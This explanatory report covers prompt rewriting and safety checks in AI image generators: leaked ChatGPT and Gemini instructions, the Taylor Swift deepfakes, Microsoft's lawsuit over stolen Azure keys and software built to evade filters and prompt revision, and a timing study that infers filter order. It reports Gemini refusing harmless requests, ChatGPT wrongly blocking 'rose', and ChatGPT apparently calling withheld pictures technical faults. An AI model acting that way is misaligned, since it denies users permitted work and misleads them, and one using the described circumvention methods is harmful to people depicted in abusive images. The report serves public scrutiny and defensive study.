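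Another copy, in *ChatGPT System Prompt* (gsans, 2024), may have caused confusion. It was labelled "Feb.2024" and still contained the diversity rule, but its conversation began on December 19, 2023. Anyone who tried to reproduce it in February would have got a version without the rule and might well have suspected a forgery. A simpler explanation is that the text was real but two months old. The dates also place the rule's removal between December 19 and the end of January.

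OpenAI did not explain the decision, and Conitzer and Leben said they could not be sure of the reason. OpenAI may still have been grounding people after it removed the rule from the system prompt. It could have moved that work into the training of ChatGPT or the generator, which a leaked prompt would not reveal.

### Gemini in February 2024

OpenAI had removed its rule before Google was criticized for a similar one. In early February 2024, Google added image generation to Gemini, using its Imagen 2 model. Users soon posted pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-style uniforms and of medieval British kings with implausible ancestry. On February 22, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that critics, including Elon Musk, were calling the company "woke".

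Raghavan said that, besides the tuning meant to show a range of people, a second cause was that the model had over time become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts entirely. He said that someone who asked for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that. The tuning explains the soldiers, and the excess caution may explain why Gemini appeared to refuse requests for pictures of white people.

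Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* attributed the failures to Gemini rewriting users' prompts to add diversity. Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) said more cautiously that Gemini seemed to insert terms such as "South Asian" before passing a prompt to the generator. It relied partly on a user's claim to have got Gemini to describe the process. Together with the pictures, these reports make rewriting the likely mechanism, though Google's account does not confirm it.

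Google had good reasons to try rewriting prompts. Platformer pointed out that Gemini has users all over the world and usually doesn't know who they are, so a varied set of pictures is more likely to include one that suits them. Rewriting can also offset a lack of diversity in the training data. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that Google's intervention "wasn't exactly elegant". He thought the problem could be solved with a lot of work, but that the team probably hadn't had the resources to do it in time.

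The tests by Wan and colleagues give some idea of how much a general diversity instruction can change a historical picture. Even without a diversity phrase, the average DALL-E 3 image showed about 1.3 more of the seven racial categories than the historical group had contained. Adding a phrase raised the excess to between 2.0 and 2.2.

The leaked copies show that OpenAI had removed its diversity rule weeks before Ars Technica credited the company with refining its instructions until they added diversity while mostly avoiding Google's problem. There was no published record of the instructions, so even a specialist news site could easily describe a rule that no longer existed.

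### Whether such instructions should be public

*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) lists several legitimate reasons to keep system prompts confidential, including protecting a company's methods and making it harder for users to find and get around safety measures. Outsiders can learn from a leaked prompt which limits exist, then test which ones depend on ChatGPT following the prompt.

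In 2024, ChatGPT replied to a user's greeting with its full instructions, dated June 30, and a reporter later obtained what seemed to be the same text, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just (accidentally) shared all of its secret rules*. Some users then tried to override the rules, and one got around a minor rule that limited each request to one image. In the tool definition from that February, the field for the number of images accepted any number and the limit appeared only in the written rules, which may be why this worked.

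An extra picture does no harm, but the same weakness would matter more in a rule against deceptive images. Keeping that rule secret would not protect it well either, since people were extracting the instructions as early as October 2023. A developer that expects its instructions to leak needs blocklists and output checks that still work after users have read the instructions.

The case for openness is that these rules changed what people received, often without their knowledge. A user could click on a picture and see that ChatGPT had added a person's descent, but could not tell whether this was company policy or a choice the model had made for that picture. The leaked text showed that it was policy. It also exposed drafting errors that an outside reader could have pointed out, such as the list with both "Caucasian" and "White".

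Gemini is a more serious example. Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* reported that Peter Gostev, an AI specialist, had shared a way to view Gemini's instructions for images about two weeks before the pause. He observed that Google was explicitly adding ethnicities to users' prompts and suggested that it was overcompensating for bias in the training data. A member of the public had identified the problem from the instructions before it became a scandal. If Google had published them at launch, it might have heard this criticism sooner, though it would still have had to act on it.

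During the controversy, the software developer John Carmack called for companies to make such rules public and "proudly stand behind their vision". He suspected that many were ashamed of them, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI image generator overcompensates for racial bias, leading to historical inaccuracies* (2024). Conitzer and Leben thought openness generally helps people find shortcomings and lets companies show each other that they are taking precautions, so that none feels pressure to abandon them. But they accepted that secrecy may be justified where knowing the prompt would help someone plan a crime. They also said OpenAI did not seem to have tried very hard to hide its DALL-E rules.

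Users also seem to favour disclosure. In a survey of 109 people by Neumann and colleagues, participants overwhelmingly wanted transparency about system prompts. The sample is small, and people who want access to a prompt may not read it, but a few interested readers can be enough, as Gostev showed. Published prompts also make changes easier to date. xAI, Musk's AI company, posts its Grok assistant's instructions on GitHub, and Neumann and colleagues could trace individual lines added and deleted over one week in July 2025. Outsiders had to use scattered copies to date OpenAI's diversity rule, and could only narrow it to a range of several weeks.

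The US government has since given companies a reason to disclose such instructions. In *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order signed in July 2025, President Trump criticized an AI model that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. The order did not name the model, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* linked the criticism to Gemini and to Meta's image generator, Imagine. The order bars federal agencies from buying language models whose developers have deliberately built in ideological judgments, unless a user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. A company could therefore defend a diversity rule more easily if it had published the rule than if users had to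 extract it.

In July 2025, Willison tried several ways of getting the instructions for ChatGPT's new study mode and got the same text each time. He noted with some relief that OpenAI mostly no longer seemed to try to prevent such leaks.

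## Users who asked for their prompts to be passed on unchanged

Under the leaked instructions, ChatGPT had to rewrite image requests, but some users asked it to pass their text to the generator unchanged (verbatim forwarding). It could not fully obey both OpenAI and these users. Sending a seven-word prompt as written, for example, would break OpenAI's rule that every prompt be more than three sentences long. OpenAI also wanted each prompt to start with the image type and to give the descent and gender of any people mentioned, which the user's text might not do.

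OpenAI had anticipated requests to leave prompts unchanged. The October 2023 instructions that Willison quoted told ChatGPT to replace the names of specific people with generic descriptions "EVEN WHEN the instructions ask for the prompt to not be changed". OpenAI presumably included this clause because it thought ChatGPT might otherwise comply with such requests. Willison believed the rules had developed over months of testing, so OpenAI's staff may well have seen ChatGPT agree to them.

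The clause also applied to artists and studios, which OpenAI listed as special cases of the same rule. None of the other rules had such a clause, so the instructions on length, image type and diversity did not tell ChatGPT what to do if a user objected. The omission suggests that OpenAI cared most about names, though it did not amount to permission to drop the other instructions. In its system card, OpenAI accepted that automatic changes might not suit every user, and said it expected to help people customise how ChatGPT worked with DALL-E 3.

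### More detail than the user wanted

Many people wanted control over the picture. In *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user described asking for "acrylic painting of a sunflower with bees". The rewriter turned these seven words into about 90, adding pollen on the bees and wispy clouds in a blue sky. The user thought the result was beautiful but "too much". They tried again with an instruction not to revise the prompt, but the rewriter revised it anyway.

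This user compared the problem to photography, where people often improve a picture by removing things. The rewriter added them instead. Another user in the same thread asked for OpenAI's logo on a green background. The revised prompt described an emblem about openness and artificial intelligence, and the generator drew a green coin with a dollar sign. OpenAI had told the rewriter to describe branded objects generically, which may explain why it left out the logo the user had asked for.

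The additions can also introduce stereotypes. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) examined the revised prompts that OpenAI returned for requests about people from different countries doing everyday activities. The revised prompts averaged 3.86 sentences and often specified gender, race, ethnicity or age. Of those about cooking, 88.46% contained the word "traditional". A user who wanted a picture of someone cooking in an ordinary modern kitchen in another country would have had good reason to ask for no changes.

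Researchers sometimes needed a fixed prompt too, since without one it is hard to tell whether a difference between two pictures came from the generator or from the rewriter's wording. *DEsignBench* (2023), a set of visual design tests for DALL-E 3, used ChatGPT's expanded prompts by default but also reported that ChatGPT would repeat a prompt exactly if asked.

### What the developer interfaces allowed

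Developers who used DALL-E 3 through OpenAI's API could not turn rewriting off, according to OpenAI's *What's new with DALL·E 3?* (November 6, 2023). But they could get results close to their original wording by including instructions to the rewriter in the prompt.

OpenAI also suggested wording for these requests. A user's copy of its API documentation, posted in the forum thread *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*, includes a sentence for developers to put before very simple prompts. In the sunflower discussion, an OpenAI employee who worked on DALL-E 3 offered one wording for short prompts and another for long ones. The short-prompt wording worked for the user with the sunflower, but the long-prompt wording did not, which the employee said was expected for such a short prompt. Other users shared their own wordings, with mixed results.

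Asking for verbatim forwarding was not a jailbreak in itself, since OpenAI explained how to do it in its documentation. But the same documentation said that OpenAI rewrote prompts "for safety reasons" as well as to add detail. A single model did both in one step, and developers had no setting to turn off only the added detail. They had to ask in ordinary language and hope that the rewriter would make only the safety changes.

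Microsoft sold access to DALL-E 3 through its Azure cloud service. Microsoft's guide to the prompt-rewriting feature, *Prompt transformation*, says that customers could not disable or customise it. In the guide's example, a request for a watercolour of the Seattle skyline becomes a paragraph with a setting sun, the Space Needle and Mount Rainier. Azure revised the prompt before running its content filters on the prompt and, where applicable, on the picture. If the filters blocked a request, Azure told the developer the category and severity of the content that caused the block.

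Both services returned the rewritten text in a field called "revised_prompt", so a developer's program could compare it with the original and count how often the rewriter had changed something. The developer could not approve the new prompt first, because it arrived with the picture. Microsoft retired DALL-E 3 on March 4, 2026.

An interface can let developers turn rewriting on or off, as Alibaba's does for its own image and video models, according to *Pixel is All You Need* (2026). Developers can use this setting to measure what the rewriter contributes, but turning rewriting off can make results much worse. In the paper's tests, which asked models to write the answer to a question inside a picture, turning rewriting on raised accuracy from 0% to as much as 91.7%.

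### An experiment in copying pictures

Users complained that rewriting made their pictures worse, and a large experiment found that this could be true. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, asked people to copy a target picture by writing prompts. They ran the experiment in December 2023 and analysed 18,560 prompts from 1,893 participants. (The number was 1,891 in The Decoder's report on an early version of the study.)

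The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 with OpenAI's normal rewriting, or DALL-E 3 with a hidden request to leave the prompt unchanged. Participants did not know which model they were using or that their prompts might be rewritten. Each person received one of 15 target images, such as a stock photo or an abstract painting, and had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best picture was in the top fifth.

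To score a prompt, the researchers generated ten pictures from it and measured how similar each was to the target. They used CLIP, a neural network that represents similar images as similar lists of numbers. The table shows the average advantage in similarity over DALL-E 2.

| Group | Advantage over DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 with a request for no changes | 0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3 with normal rewriting | 0.0069 |

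Normal rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2, with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 76%. The full advantage was modest, at about 0.19 standard deviations, and people using DALL-E 3 with rewriting still did better than people using DALL-E 2. The Decoder's summary wrongly implied that rewriting made pictures 58% worse.

Part of the explanation may be how people learned to use the model. When the researchers ran people's DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 3, they saw about half of the improvement. The other half came from people adapting their prompts to DALL-E 3, for example by writing longer descriptions. A rewriter can interfere with this trial and error, because a change in the picture may come from words the user never wrote. When the researchers read the revised prompts, they found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning.

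Jahani and colleagues reported in the appendix to an earlier version of their paper that GPT-4 still changed 59% of the prompts from the group with the hidden request. The changes were smaller than under normal rewriting. On a scale where 100 means identical text, the average similarity between the original and revised prompts was 77, compared with 44 under normal rewriting. If these remaining changes also made copying harder, the 58% figure understates the harm from rewriting.

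This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's longer prompts made DALL-E 3 more accurate, but OpenAI's judge did not count unrequested objects. An extra cloud did not lower the score in that test, but it made the picture less like the target in the copying task.

A second experiment in 2025 supports this explanation. Jahani and colleagues gave 1,857 people short briefs for logos, such as one with a pine tree, hops and barley for a family brewery in Vermont. A language model that can read images then chose the logo in each pair that better fitted the brief. This time, rewriting raised the score by 3.2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

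The argument that forwarding prompts unchanged gives better results is strong when the user has a particular picture in mind, and weak when any good picture would do. *Boogu-Image-0.1* proposed that a rewriter should never do worse than the unchanged prompt, but what counts as worse depends on what the user is trying to do. A rewriter would have to infer that from a few words, and participants who were copying something did not always reveal it in their prompts.

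### The rose that ChatGPT would not draw

In early 2025, people began asking for unchanged prompts for a different reason. A user asked ChatGPT for a picture of a stained-glass rose, and it replied that there was a policy issue. The user pointed out that nobody owns the copyright to stained-glass roses, and ChatGPT agreed that the request had been flagged by mistake. Describing the flower in very general terms produced a picture, but of a hibiscus or some generic bloom. The user took the problem to OpenAI's forum in a thread titled *Why won't ChatGPT draw a stained glass rose?*

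Others had the same trouble. One person in *Unable to generate image*, another forum thread, wanted a blue rose in memory of people with ME/CFS, a chronic illness. ChatGPT produced a blue hyacinth, a white lily, a bouquet and a field of blue roses, but never one rose by itself. Another user could not make a picture for a Valentine's Day challenge. On February 7, curt.kennedy (2025) wrote in that thread that OpenAI knew about the problem. Someone later replied that "rose" was still blocked after OpenAI announced a fix on its status page.

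These reports suggest that a prompt check was matching the word "rose", since ChatGPT itself did not refuse, and both "roses" and other flowers were accepted. Some users blamed a blocklist of Disney characters, but the person who first suggested this called it a guess, and another thought it unlikely. ChatGPT's explanations were no more reliable. In *Can not generate Quilts, or textile images in ChatGPT*, it speculated that the system was over-flagging certain combinations of flowers.

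ChatGPT's rewriting made a faulty filter harder to avoid, so people tried to stop it from changing their prompts. In one example from the quilt thread, a user had avoided the singular "rose", but ChatGPT changed the prompt before sending it. In the stained-glass thread, a user explained that ChatGPT could put the blocked word back in, and recommended asking it to leave the prompt alone.

The rose example also helps answer whether OpenAI's blocklists applied to the user's words or to the revised prompt, which its system card had left open. If restoring a word in the revised prompt could cause a block, at least one check must have been applied to that prompt by 2025. A side effect is that rewriting can improve safety. When a user describes something forbidden in innocent words, the rewriter may replace them with plainer ones that a check can recognise. Forwarding prompts verbatim loses this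 benefit, although OpenAI never described it as a purpose of rewriting.

### What verbatim forwarding removes

Even if ChatGPT passes a prompt on unchanged, this removes only the protections that depend on rewriting. The others still operate, though some of them receive the user's original wording instead of a rewritten prompt.

| Protection | Effect of verbatim forwarding |
|---|---|
| Training-data filter | None, because OpenAI applied it before training |
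| Chat-model refusal | Remains, because ChatGPT still reads the request |
| Prompt check on the conversation | Remains |
| Prompt check on the text sent to the generator | Remains, but reads the user's words |
| Removal of names and brands | Lost |
| Grounding of people | Lost |
| Output check | Remains |

The experiment by Jahani and colleagues gives some evidence that the other checks stayed active. The researchers discarded 305 prompts from the DALL-E 2 group and the group with the hidden request because safety errors kept them from generating enough pictures. The participants were copying harmless images, so most of the errors were probably false blocks. Some may have come from DALL-E 2 rather than DALL-E 3, since the researchers ran the prompts on both.

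For a request like the sunflower, passing the prompt on unchanged affects only style. The picture may have less detail or a plainer composition, which the user has said is fine. The same is true of most complaints in the forum threads.

Losing grounding matters more, although it does not make a picture forbidden. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) tested 14 prompts about jobs on Stable Diffusion 3.5, making four pictures for each. With the original prompts, eight jobs had no women in any picture and four had no men. After ChatGPT rewrote the prompts, only one job still had no pictures of the underrepresented gender. Rewrites by Anthropic's Claude left no such jobs, but those by Meta's Llama left seven, so the benefit depends heavily on the rewriter. The study used a different generator, but DALL-E 3 had similar defaults. The loss would also have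 been smaller after OpenAI dropped its diversity rule in the winter of 2023–24, unless it had moved that work elsewhere.

Forwarding prompts unchanged could most clearly affect safety when they contain people's names. The risk is limited for a president, because the blocklist can catch the name and an output check can still recognise the face. The risk is greater for people famous enough for the generator to draw but not famous enough to be on OpenAI's lists. Name removal could protect them because it applied even to people ChatGPT did not recognise. This is probably why OpenAI told ChatGPT to ignore requests for unchanged prompts only when the prompts contained people's names.

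That instruction worked only if ChatGPT followed it. GPT-4 changed 59% of prompts despite the hidden request, so users could not count on it to forward their prompts verbatim. But this doesn't show that it would still make safety changes when asked to leave a prompt alone. The participants were describing shopping baskets and paintings, and many of GPT-4's changes may have added more of the unwanted detail. Someone would have to repeat the test with prompts that contained names to find out whether GPT-4 would still remove them.

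A developer can rely less on the rewriter by checking the final prompt before it reaches the generator. Azure's filters ran after the rewriting step, so they could still catch a prompt that the rewriter had left unchanged or made worse. They could not provide the protections that existed only in the rewriting, such as replacing the names of people who weren't on any list.

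## Misuse of Microsoft's image tools in 2024

Microsoft's Azure service for developers rewrote every DALL-E prompt. The company also offered free image tools to the public, and in January 2024 reporters linked one of them to sexualised fake pictures of the singer Taylor Swift. That winter, a Microsoft engineer warned publicly that DALL-E 3 was unsafe. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that it accused of making harmful images with stolen Azure credentials. A rewriter clearly handled the requests in the Azure case, but it is unclear whether one did in the others.

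### The fake pictures of Taylor Swift

The AI Incident Database's *Microsoft Designer* page dates the incident to January 24, 2024, when explicit deepfakes of Taylor Swift were spreading on X. The deepfake-detection company Reality Defender found at least a couple of dozen different images, according to NewsNation's *Deepfake explicit images of Taylor Swift spread on social media*. Gizmodo reported that one image stayed online for 17 hours and drew 45 million views before X banned the account that shared it. X blocked searches for Swift's name, and the White House press secretary said the administration was "alarmed by the reports".

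404 Media, a technology news site, reported the link to Microsoft. Its first report, quoted in Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*, traced the pictures to a group on the messaging app Telegram that shared abusive images of women. The group's tools included a free Microsoft image generator. 404 Media's follow-up, *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*, identified the tool as Microsoft Designer and said the pictures had come from the Telegram group and from 4chan, an anonymous message board.

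This is good evidence that people in the group used Designer to make pictures of celebrities, but weaker evidence that Designer made the pictures that went viral, since the group may have used other tools too. Later coverage did not always make this distinction. Columbia Journalism Review cited 404 Media for the claim that Designer had generated the Swift images, while Neowin's *Microsoft patched the Designer AI loophole* said the group had "allegedly" used it.

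Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, also traced the pictures to 4chan. According to OODA Loop's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge*, Graphika found that users there had competed daily for weeks to defeat the filters on popular image generators and make sexual images of famous women, including singers and politicians. The generators they tried included Designer and OpenAI's DALL-E, so at least two tools could have made any given picture. A researcher at Media Matters, a nonprofit, said that fake pornographic pictures of Swift had been on 4chan for months, which makes it even harder to match a picture to a tool.

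Microsoft told 404 Media on Friday, January 26, that it was investigating. A spokesperson said its code of conduct banned such images and people who repeatedly tried to make them could lose access. By the following Monday, Microsoft had added protections to Designer. The quick change suggests that Microsoft had found something to fix, though not necessarily the weakness behind the Swift pictures.

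It is unclear whether Designer rewrote prompts. The spokesperson mentioned content filtering, operational monitoring and abuse detection, but not rewriting. The prompt box is not conclusive either, because an interface can accept a plain prompt and rewrite it internally, as OpenAI's API did with DALL-E 3.

If Designer did make the pictures, at least two checks failed or were missing, one on the prompt and one on the output. The second failure is more serious, because sexual content is visible in the finished picture no matter what the prompt said. Microsoft had its own safety systems, and it is not clear whether Designer also used OpenAI's classifier for sexual images.

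Even a good classifier would have been unlikely to block every violating image in a daily competition. OpenAI's classifier missed 6.1% of the violating images from its early trial. At that rate, if each miss is independent of the others, someone who generates 20 such images has about a 72% chance of getting at least one through. A group that keeps trying for weeks is almost certain to succeed, and a single image can then spread. The defence therefore also has to detect people who keep trying, which is presumably why Microsoft warned that they could lose access for repeated attempts.

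### Shane Jones's warnings

Shane Jones was a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft who worked on AI products for retail customers. In December 2023, he discovered that he could get around some of the protections against harmful images, according to Capital Brief. In January 2024, he said that DALL-E 3 had vulnerabilities that made it easy to create violent or sexually explicit images. Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter* reported his allegation that Microsoft's legal team had blocked his attempts to alert the public.

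Jones met US Senate staff in February. On March 6, he sent letters to US regulators and Microsoft's board, Fortune (2024) reported. One letter went to Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. The FTC confirmed receiving the letter but declined to comment further.

He made two kinds of complaint, which need different evidence. One was that in December he had found a way to deliberately bypass the safeguards. OpenAI said that it had investigated his report and that his technique did not bypass its safety systems. Outsiders could not easily judge who was right, because publishing the technique so that people could test it would also have shown them how to misuse it.

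The other complaint was that Copilot Designer, Microsoft's image tool, could produce harmful images for people who were not trying to get around its safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft engineer flags Copilot Designer concerns* (2024) reports that Microsoft introduced the tool in March 2023 as Bing Image Creator and that it ran on DALL-E 3 by the time of the complaint. Jones wrote to Khan that one of the most concerning risks was that the tool could "add harmful content despite a benign request from the user". In a report carried by The Durango Herald, he gave the prompt "car accident" as an example and said that DALL-E 3 tended to include pictures that sexually objectified women even when nobody had asked for them.

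Jones also told CNBC that he had used the tool to make pictures of teenagers playing with assault rifles, and that it produced images that might break copyright law, Quartz reported. In his letters, he also listed conspiracy theories, drug use and the misuse of company trademarks. He objected to Microsoft marketing the tool as safe, including for children, despite what he called "systemic issues", according to CNN.

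A user may have asked for a picture of armed teenagers, in which case the question is whether Microsoft's rules or filters should have allowed it. But when the prompt "car accident" produces a sexualised woman, a prompt check could not reasonably have prevented it, because those words have many innocent uses. Preventing such images would require changing the generator or checking the finished picture.

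OpenAI's testing found that DALL-E 3 still sometimes produced suggestive pictures from innocent prompts at launch, which makes this part of Jones's account believable. But Jones's examples do not establish how often this happened in Copilot Designer. Someone who spends three months looking for bad pictures will find more of them than an ordinary user, and a "tendency" could mean one picture in five or one in five hundred.

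Jones blamed DALL-E 3 for the unwanted content, but a prompt rewriter could also have caused it. The prompt "car accident" leaves almost the whole scene open. If a language model expanded it into a paragraph, that paragraph might have included a woman, and DALL-E 3 would then have followed the prompt. If Copilot Designer sent the two words unchanged, the woman came from DALL-E 3's own associations. Without the prompt that DALL-E 3 received, one cannot tell from the picture whether a language model rewrote the original or, if it did, which model introduced the unwanted content.

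Microsoft responded to the March letters by citing its "robust internal reporting channels" for investigating and fixing such problems. This response addressed where Jones should complain more than whether he was right. By then, he had spent three months trying to get the company to act. He wrote that he had repeatedly urged Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer until it had better safeguards, and that the company had "refused that recommendation".

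Microsoft made some changes that week. CNBC, which had recreated several of the scenes Jones described, reported on March 8 that the tool now blocked the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. The prompt "car accident" still produced violent pictures.

Blocking phrases was a step back towards the word filters of DALL-E 2. It stopped particular prompts that had embarrassed Microsoft, but it also stopped harmless uses of the same phrases, such as campaign posters for either side of the abortion debate. It did not address why a generator would add disturbing material to a neutral phrase, and Microsoft could hardly block every ordinary phrase that sometimes produced such images.

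### Stolen access to Azure

In July 2024, someone stole an Azure customer's API key for an image generator and used it to make sexualised pictures of celebrities. The key was a string of 52 random letters and numbers that identified the paying customer's software. Phillip Misner, who led Microsoft's AI incident team, and his colleagues revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board. Microsoft described the incident in May 2025, after it had led to the company's first lawsuit to stop people from creating harmful AI content.

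Microsoft filed the suit on December 19, 2024, in a federal court in Virginia, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). It originally sued ten people whose names it did not know. The court made the papers public on January 10, 2025, after authorising Microsoft to seize a website the group used. Steven Masada, a lawyer in the company's Digital Crimes Unit, announced the case that day. In *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, he wrote that the group had found customers' credentials on public websites, broken into their accounts and resold the access with instructions for making harmful content.

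CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reported that neither Microsoft's announcement nor its initial complaint described what the images showed. Microsoft described them on February 27 in Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), which accuses the group of producing thousands of harmful images, including misogynistic pictures and intimate images of celebrities made without their consent.

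Microsoft alleges that the scheme relied on two pieces of software. One, called de3u, gave users a simple interface for generating images with DALL-E. The other ran on a server between de3u and Azure, where it attached stolen keys to the requests and forwarded them. TechRadar's *Microsoft claims its servers were illegally accessed to make unsafe AI content* said that the group had built de3u to steal the keys, but according to the complaint, de3u was a tool for using keys that the group already had.

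The complaint covers several safeguards, and Microsoft's later account adds some detail about what happened to them.

| Safeguard | Purpose | What Microsoft says happened |
|---|---|---|
| API keys | Admit only approved customers | The group stole keys from several American companies |
| Prompt revision | Make prompts safer, for example those about public figures | The group designed de3u to try to prevent it |
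| Content filters | Block hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content in prompts and pictures | Users made thousands of harmful images despite the filters |
| Abuse monitoring | Find customers who repeatedly break the rules | Microsoft discovered the misuse in late July 2024 |
| Content Credentials | Label a picture as the work of Microsoft's AI | The labels helped investigators trace many pictures, though the group's system could remove them |

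The first failure was in access control. Microsoft's May account says that customers had left the keys exposed on a public platform, but the amended complaint says that exactly how the group obtained all of them is unknown. The threat of suspension may deter people from misusing their own accounts, but it was a weaker protection here because the stolen keys put somebody else's account at risk. If Azure's monitoring flagged a stolen key, the normal procedure was to email the customer, not the person who had made the pictures.

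Investigators say that users then deliberately worked around the content filters, and that Microsoft has since fixed the weaknesses they exploited. Microsoft did not say whether any of the stolen keys belonged to customers with permission to change their filter settings, so it is hard to know how many of the pictures got past Azure's default protection.

Microsoft's complaint states that Azure rewrote all DALL-E prompts by default. Its example of a normal request asks for Clippy, Microsoft's old cartoon assistant, in a cowboy hat, and Azure's reply includes a revised prompt. A later passage suggests that revision was more limited, saying it can happen, for instance, when a prompt contains words that trigger the content filters. The first description is probably more accurate, since the Clippy request was revised even though it is unlikely to have triggered the filters.

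Microsoft alleges only that de3u was designed "to try to prevent" the revision of prompts. It does not say whether, or how often, this worked. TechRadar reported that de3u circumvented both the filters and the revision of prompts, so that DALL-E made images it would not normally allow. The amended complaint is less definite about revision.

The attempt to avoid prompt rewriting is not clear evidence of bad intent by itself, since OpenAI had told its own developers how to ask for fewer changes. It is suspicious here because the software also reported when Azure had rejected a prompt for breaking the content policy. Microsoft argues that these features, together with the stolen access, helped the group work out how to evade its controls.

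Stopping the rewriter also would not have been enough to make the worst of these images. The complaint says that revision dealt with diversity, deceptive pictures of political candidates, public figures and protected material, among other risks. It does not list sexual content, which the filters mainly handled. A sexual picture of a celebrity therefore had to get past the filters even if Azure had passed on the user's prompt exactly as written. If revision was still working, it had also failed to keep the celebrity out of the image.

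Microsoft may be able to tell which of these happened. Azure normally stored prompts and images for up to 30 days so staff could investigate abuse, and the company says it has analysed thousands of malicious prompts. It kept the prompts and images out of its court filings to avoid spreading them, which protects the victims but prevents anyone outside the case from comparing what users typed with what DALL-E received.

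### The defendants and the state of the case

In February 2025, Microsoft named four of the people it was suing: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It alleges that Yadegarnia controlled the website and code for de3u, and that the other three had versions of the server software. Yuen's version was for Google's cloud service rather than Azure, and the other two versions could reach several companies' AI models, so the alleged scheme extended beyond DALL-E. Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) rightly presents the men's involvement as Microsoft's claim.

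Microsoft had identified two more people, one in Illinois and one in Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois for a similar reason, but kept the option to refile them. The amended complaint also lists seven unnamed users. Microsoft accuses four of making harmful images of celebrities. The other three allegedly used the stolen access but do not appear to have made anything that broke the content rules. By May, Microsoft referred to ten users and did not explain the difference.

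Seizing the website helped investigators identify members of the group. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how members speculated online about who the unnamed defendants were. Some posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers, and several suspected members emailed the lawyers to blame somebody else. Investigators used the resulting tips to build the case.

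Microsoft is suing under several laws, including those on computer fraud, trademarks and organised crime. It also relies on American copyright law, which forbids getting around technical measures that control access to a protected work. Microsoft argues that its Azure software is such a work, and that the group reached otherwise closed parts of it by evading the content filters. If a court accepted this, evading an image filter could be unlawful in itself, whatever the picture showed and even if no stolen key was used. But the defendants are also accused of using stolen keys, which control access in a more ordinary sense, so a court could rule for Microsoft without deciding whether evading the filters was unlawful.

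No judgment has been reported. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the Digital Crimes Unit's cases with entries up to June 2026, says that a court order to seize the group's domains cut off its revenue, but mentions no arrests and no ruling on the claims. Microsoft reports arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt for two other cases there, so it would probably have mentioned a similar result here. In May 2025, Microsoft said it was referring other people to law enforcement agencies in the United States and elsewhere for criminal charges.

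## Experiments that measured what the rewriter does

In the Azure case, outsiders could not compare what users typed with what DALL-E received. Researchers could make that comparison with their own prompts because OpenAI's API returned the revised text with each image. Some have also tested the filters around the rewriter, or built a substitute rewriter they could switch on and off.

Blocked requests are harder to study because an error message rarely shows which check caused it. In *Exposing the Guardrails*, Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025) learned more by timing the responses.

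### What response times reveal

The checks on an image request run in order. A program can compare words with a list almost instantly, but a language model needs a few seconds to write a paragraph, and the generator needs several more to draw the picture. A fast rejection therefore probably came from an early check on the text, and a slow one from a check on the finished picture. Security researchers call this kind of clue a side channel because it comes from something other than the system's answer.

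Villa and colleagues first tried the method on DALL-E 2. They chose 25 words and names that it always rejected, and paired each with an altered version that a simple word list would not match. DALL-E 2 rejected both versions, but it consistently rejected the originals within a quarter of a second and took longer to reject the altered ones. Evidently a blocklist caught the originals, and a slower check behind it caught the altered versions.

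The fastest rejection through the API took 1.07 seconds with DALL-E 3, compared with under 0.14 seconds with DALL-E 2. Either the rewriter ran before the first filter, or the first filter was slower. Identical prompts were sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected, which makes it more likely that the rewriter ran first, because it chooses its words partly at random. Most rejections arrived within five seconds. A small second group arrived at around 12.5 seconds, slightly after the most common time for a successful picture, which suggests a check on the finished picture.

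Villa and colleagues could time ChatGPT more precisely, measuring the writing and the drawing separately, because its server sent the revised prompt to the user's browser while the language model was still writing it. The page never displayed this text. Across 362 harmless requests, a cutoff of 4.8 seconds separated the two stages with only five errors.

They then collected 40 error messages. Those that cited the content policy tended to come early, and those that reported a problem with DALL-E all came after the 4.8-second mark. The researchers think the late errors came from an output check. If so, ChatGPT was reporting a technical fault to people when the system had drawn their picture and withheld it. The internal message for these errors instructed ChatGPT to use the word "issues" and did not mention policy. However, forty errors is a small sample, and a real fault in the generator would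 also appear late.

### Whether DALL-E 3 kept the old filters

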